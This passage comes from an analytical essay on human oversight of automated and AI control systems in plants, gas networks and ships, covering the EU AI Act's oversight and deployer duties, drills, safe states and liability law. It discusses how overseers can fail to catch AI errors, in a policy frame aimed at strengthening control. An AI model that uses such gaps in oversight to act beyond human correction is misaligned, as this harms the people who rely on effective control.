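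Scheduled manual operation lets operators practise on the real plant. Bainbridge suggested letting them take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. At Yokkaichi, half an hour in an eight-hour shift would be about 6 per cent of the time. If the 40 per cent steam saving disappeared during that half-hour, the overall saving would fall only slightly, to 37.5 per cent. But operators used to move the valves about every 15 minutes, so half an hour would give them only two decisions. One full manual shift in every sixteen would take the same share of time and let them see the effects of about thirty settings in a row. The plant would need its interlocks in service and an experienced colleague nearby, because manual running has its own risks. Operators cannot practise this way on a reactor's protection system or during a grid cascade, so they must use simulators for those cases.

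Drilled fallback tests the handover. The owner switches off the automation, on a simulator or at a safe moment on the plant, and times how long the crew needs to understand the situation and bring it under control. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, write that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. This is a rule of thumb based on accidents, the literature and discussions with experts. A drill would measure the time at each plant. It should include the old equipment, the telephones and the night shift, because a fallback that exists only in a manual may depend on someone who has retired. Drills with deliberately wrong advice could also measure c and f. Bainbridge warns, however, against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting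 it.

Engineers can also give operators more time. In 2026 Havtil, which regulates safety in Norway's offshore industry, described a method for automated drilling called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the system moves to a temporary safe state while the driller works out what is going on, instead of shutting down abruptly or handing over everything at once. Rodica Mihai of the research institute NORCE, who works on the method, also wants such systems to show how uncertain their data are without overwhelming people with detail. Her group's article illustrates the dangers with three invented scenarios, but trials with drillers would be better evidence. Lecture slides from NASA similarly recommend making automation more transparent to reduce the losses when it fails.

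A temporary safe state helps only if the process has one and it lasts longer than the crew needs. When a drill shows that the crew regularly takes ten minutes and the process allows three, more training may close some of the gap, but the owner should no longer count the crew as a safeguard against that failure. Bainbridge argued that if a failure is too fast for people, the plant must have a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

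## Laws that require a person able to intervene: the EU AI Act and the code for autonomous ships

An owner may have to keep a crew even when a drill shows that it is too slow to serve as a safeguard, because the law requires someone to be able to intervene. Pöhler and colleagues suggested that in some cases only the lack of a legal framework prevents full autonomy. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, now provides such a framework and includes an article on human oversight. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing another for ships that can sail without a crew.

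### Which control rooms the AI Act covers

The Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" AI systems, and its Annex III lists uses that qualify. Point 2 covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Point 5 includes software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. The annex does not list chemical plants, so in Europe an AI like the one at Yokkaichi would be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a regulated product such as pressure equipment. Aviation has its own regime under EASA.

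For most control rooms, then, much depends on what "safety component" means. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its provider, usually the developer, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The omnibus excludes AI that only optimises performance or automates work in ways unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the definition by labelling such a system an optimiser.

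The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the new definition became law, and they apply a narrower test to infrastructure. According to a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company using it must be designated by its government as a critical entity. The same software would fall outside point 2 if a company without that designation used it in its control room.

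The European Commission illustrates the test with examples, several of them from control rooms:

| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water monitoring system | High-risk |
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | High-risk |
| Anomaly detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Forecast of electricity demand, with separate safety functions | Not high-risk |
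| Maintenance predictor for gas pipelines, with separate safety systems | Not high-risk |
| Warning of an impending outage, on which grid operators may act | Not high-risk |

The last classification is doubtful. The Commission reasons that the warning only gives operators more options and that a false warning would not cause an outage. It does not discuss a failure to warn, which misled the operators in Ohio in 2003. Advisory software can become essential once people rely on it alone to notice trouble.

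The draft guidelines are also hard to apply consistently. They treat one anomaly detector for the grid as high-risk and another, whose findings an operator checks, as not high-risk, although people make the decisions in both cases. Yet Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under one of the draft's general principles, human involvement does not affect the classification. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark.

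### What Article 14 demands of the system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and bring the system to a stop in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

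None of these requirements obliges a person to approve each action. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 does normally require at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for gas, electricity or ambulances, so an operator on the loop can satisfy it in those sectors.

Sharma and Pursiainen also read the Act as permitting fully automated operation. They point out that oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. Such limits are useful for an AI that acts within milliseconds, because nobody could stop an individual action. People could still set the limits, review the AI's performance after each event and switch it off before the next one. This reading fits the requirement that oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but no court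 has yet decided whether such oversight is enough.

Some requirements are weaker than they look. For example, knowing about automation bias does not by itself help people tell bad decisions from good ones. The power to override can be dangerous when a machine has coordinated several parties, as happened over Überlingen. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" would let a provider restrict the override in such a case if it could justify doing so.

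### What Article 26 demands of the company

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

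The article sets no minimum crew, response time or hours of manual practice, and it leaves companies free to organise their own resources. The traditional American rules for reactor crews are much stricter. The words "authority" and "support" could still matter in practice. A company whose operators feel they must telephone a manager before switching off the AI has probably not given them enough authority, and one that has a single controller cover two workstations at night has not given enough support.

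The duty to suspend a risky system may prove the most demanding. A company can suspend the system safely only if it has another way to run the process and people who know how to do it. If its last operators with manual experience have retired, it may be unable to comply.

The omnibus relaxed a separate duty to train staff in the use of AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent.

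Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can also acquire the provider's duties without developing any AI, by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A water company that connected a commercial AI agent to its pumps as a safety component would have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and declare that the system complies. The agent's developer would normally have to help, but under the omnibus it can avoid this by clearly specifying that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

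### The delay to December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

Authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standards complies with the Act. In May 2026 only three were available in draft, according to Data Protection Report. They covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, so providers still had no detailed standard on human oversight. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published its own guide to Article 14. The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines until 23 June, and lawyers expect a final version before the duties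 begin.

For some equipment the delay will last much longer. A system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers a whole model, including units sold later. A supplier could launch a controller in November 2027 and still sell identical units to private companies in 2035 without meeting Article 14. This spares companies from replacing equipment that works, but gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, including those that would make the system easier to supervise.

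### An AI that sets valves in a gas network

Suppose a gas company that counts as a critical entity buys an AI to set the valves that feed its pipelines. The AI keeps the pressure steady while saving energy on compression, and it moves the valves without human approval.

It is not obvious whether this AI is high-risk. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. The European Commission follows this description when it compares an AI that spots overweight loads on bridges to an emergency button. By that test, an additional pressure alarm would be high-risk, but the AI that controls the pressure might not be, because a gas network cannot run without pressure control. The Act would then, perversely, regulate the alarm more strictly than the controller.

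The July definition points to a more sensible answer, that the valve controller is high-risk, because a bad valve setting could cause an explosion. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines class an efficiency optimiser in a household gas appliance as a safety component because its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Although the appliance comes under the rules for products and the network under Annex III, the danger is much the same, so a prudent company would assume that its valve controller is high-risk.

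How much a human overseer could do depends on how fast the pressure changes. At constant temperature, the approximate rate is:

dp/dt = p₀ × (Q_in − Q_out) / V

Here p₀ is atmospheric pressure, about 1 bar, V is the volume of the pipes, and Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out, measured at atmospheric pressure. In a long pipeline with a volume of 2,000 cubic metres, the pressure falls by 10 bar an hour if the AI lets 20,000 cubic metres an hour more flow out than in. An operator who starts with a margin of 10 bar has an hour to notice and correct the setting.

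A local network that serves houses may hold only 100 cubic metres. If a valve opens too far and admits 1,200 cubic metres an hour more than customers use, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute and uses up a margin of 0.05 bar in 15 seconds. No operator could be an effective safeguard there, so the network needs a mechanical valve that shuts by itself.

Something similar happened without AI in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts in September 2018. Workers disconnected an old gas main while the pressure regulators were still taking their readings from it. As the pressure in the old main fell, the regulators opened wider and sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. The backup regulators failed in the same way because they also took their readings from the old main. The fires and explosions killed one person and injured more than 20. The gas company's control room received high-pressure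 alarms within minutes, but its staff could not close the valves from there.

Applied to the valve controller, Articles 14 and 26 would probably give these results:

| | Likely to comply | Unlikely to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The AI moves valves by itself while an operator watches | The AI moves valves and nobody has the job of watching |
| Information | The operator sees readings directly from the sensors | The operator sees only the AI's summary |
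| Override | The operator can return any valve to the old controllers at once | The operator needs a manager's permission |
| Stopping | The old controllers take over and hold a safe pressure | The valves stay wherever the AI left them |
| Fast failures | A separate shut-off valve with its own sensor | An operator who would have to react in 15 seconds |
| Staffing | Overseers regularly practise manual control | Overseers have never run the network by hand |

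Closing every valve would also be a poor way to stop, because it would cut off people's heating and engineers would have to visit each home before safely restoring the gas. The safe state here is a network that keeps running under simpler control.

### A ship's master who may be ashore

The AI Act leaves each company to decide who will oversee its systems, whereas the law of the sea has always assumed that every ship has one person in command. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of each of their ships, and the collision regulations require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". Neither text expressly requires the master to be aboard, but both were written when nobody could command a ship remotely.

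In 2018 the IMO began to examine which of its rules would obstruct autonomous ships. It defined four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with some automated processes to a ship that makes its own decisions. It then started work on a code for autonomous cargo ships. In June 2025 its Maritime Safety Committee planned a voluntary code for May 2026, followed by a period of practical experience. It planned to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

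A voluntary code is not binding by itself, but a country can require ships that fly its flag to comply with it. On this timetable, shipowners would have to follow the older treaties and national law until 2032.

An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Drafts of the code build on this principle with requirements for remote operations centres, the control rooms from which people monitor or steer such ships. The drafts also require operating limits for the ship and fallback states that it can enter when it leaves those limits or loses contact with the centre.

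The master can therefore be on the loop, much like an overseer under the AI Act, except that responsibility rests with one identifiable person. Another treaty, SOLAS, forbids shipowners to prevent the master from making any decision the master considers necessary for safety. A master who works in the same building as the company's managers may need that protection more than one at sea.

"The means to intervene" should include enough time. Two ships heading straight for each other at 15 knots close at 30 knots, so an alert at 3 nautical miles gives the master six minutes. To allow the ten minutes that Johnsen and Park suggest for a crisis, the alert would have to come at 5 nautical miles. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian maritime safety researcher, says in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that meaningful control is "not just a symbolic emergency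 button" but also requires real authority, awareness of the situation and enough time. A code that required centres to prove all three in exercises would be much stronger than one that required only a working control panel.

### Who pays when no person made the decision

Pöhler and colleagues also base their case for human intervention on liability. But the law has at least two aims, to compensate victims and to punish wrongdoers, and compensation often does not require that anyone made a bad decision.

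Under strict liability, or liability without fault, victims must show that a product or activity harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the valve controller caused an explosion that destroyed a house, the homeowner could claim against the controller's manufacturer. The homeowner would have to prove the damage, a defect in the controller and a causal link between them, but would not have to identify anyone who chose the valve setting.

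German law goes further for gas pipelines. With a few exceptions, such as natural disasters, the owner is liable for harm from escaping gas, whether an operator, a spring or an AI opened the valve.

Nuclear law is the clearest example. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which many countries with reactors have joined, a plant's operator is liable for nuclear damage even if it was not at fault. The operator is the company that holds the licence, not the person at the controls. Victims can normally sue only the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. In return, countries may limit the operator's liability, though the revised Paris Convention sets a minimum of 700 million euros for a power reactor. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security. Governments designed this system in the 1960s so that victims would not have to work out who in a complicated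 industry had made the mistake. The same reasoning suits a control room where software from several suppliers makes the decisions.

Liability to pay compensation therefore does not require a human decision. Strict liability may even make owners more neutral about autonomy, because a company that pays for every accident has a reason to choose whichever arrangement causes the fewest. If it pays only when its staff were careless, it may prefer to keep an operator who can take the blame.

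Victims still face difficulties under the new directive. A wrong decision does not prove that a controller is defective, because the test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect perfection. Courts may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help a victim if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. But in most countries the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could bring back part of the responsibility gap for an AI that learned its own behaviour.

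The evidence may also be gone by the time a victim sues. Under the directive, victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for only six months. A company could therefore delete its logs on schedule and leave a victim unable to show what the AI did. Claims that do depend on fault are even harder, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

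The argument from liability is strongest in criminal law. Most serious offences require intent, recklessness or negligence, and a machine has none of these. But a court can look for negligence among the people who installed or staffed the system, as the Swiss court did after Überlingen when it convicted managers who had arranged the night shift.

Prosecutors may find it easier to charge the person nearest to the machine. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Keeping a person in the loop would make such prosecutions easier, but that is a bad reason to do it if the person cannot prevent the harm.

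### Green's objection to oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan published the best-known criticism of such laws, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a promise of human oversight reassures the public and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this case before the agency goes ahead.

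The AI Act is open to this criticism. For infrastructure, the provider assesses whether its own system complies, and no outside body has to check it before it goes on sale. The system is listed in a national register rather than the public EU database. A supplier could declare that operators can oversee its valve controller effectively without having timed any operator using it, and the people living above the pipes would have no opportunity to object.

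One reply is that Green takes too narrow a view of oversight. Gaube and colleagues accept that supervision is sometimes beyond human ability, but they divide it into layers. An operator watches events as they happen, engineers look for patterns over weeks and can retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. Someone who could never catch one bad valve setting in 15 seconds might notice from a month of records that the AI was running closer and closer to its limits. Gaube and colleagues rightly define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. However, their framework does not show that the layers do this, and adding layers can lead each person to assume that someone else is checking.

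Another reply is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a system that people cannot supervise is unlawful even if it has a stop button. This is legally correct, but it helps only if an authority finds the problem before an accident happens.

Errors are also easier to detect in control rooms than in many of the government uses of algorithms that worried Green. If an AI sets a valve wrongly, the pressure usually shows it, so a company can score its operators in drills, whereas nobody can find out whether a person kept in jail on an algorithm's advice would have committed a crime if released. Providers must already include an assessment of the oversight measures in their technical documentation, so authorities could ask for drill results without any change in the law. This would meet much of the first part of Green's proposal, but it would not provide any public review.

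### Conditions and outright barriers

A few rules block autonomy for now. Large American reactors must have licensed people at the controls, and EASA has no route to approve an AI that controls a sector of airspace by itself. But the AI Act and the plans for autonomous ships mostly allow a machine to act first, as long as someone has the knowledge, authority and means to step in.

A strict enough condition can still amount to a ban. An AI would fail Article 14, however well it performed on average, if it acted faster than people could follow, had no independent protection behind it and could not stop safely. It is reasonable to keep such a system out of a gas network. The owner could usually make it lawful by narrowing its limits and adding a separate shut-off valve and a fallback controller, without requiring a person to approve its decisions.

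Laws also change faster than plants do. In 2026 the EU postponed its oversight requirements by sixteen months, and the NRC adopted lighter operator rules for some new reactors and proposed more. A control room may run for forty years, so an owner who keeps operators only because the law requires them could lose that reason long before the equipment wears out.
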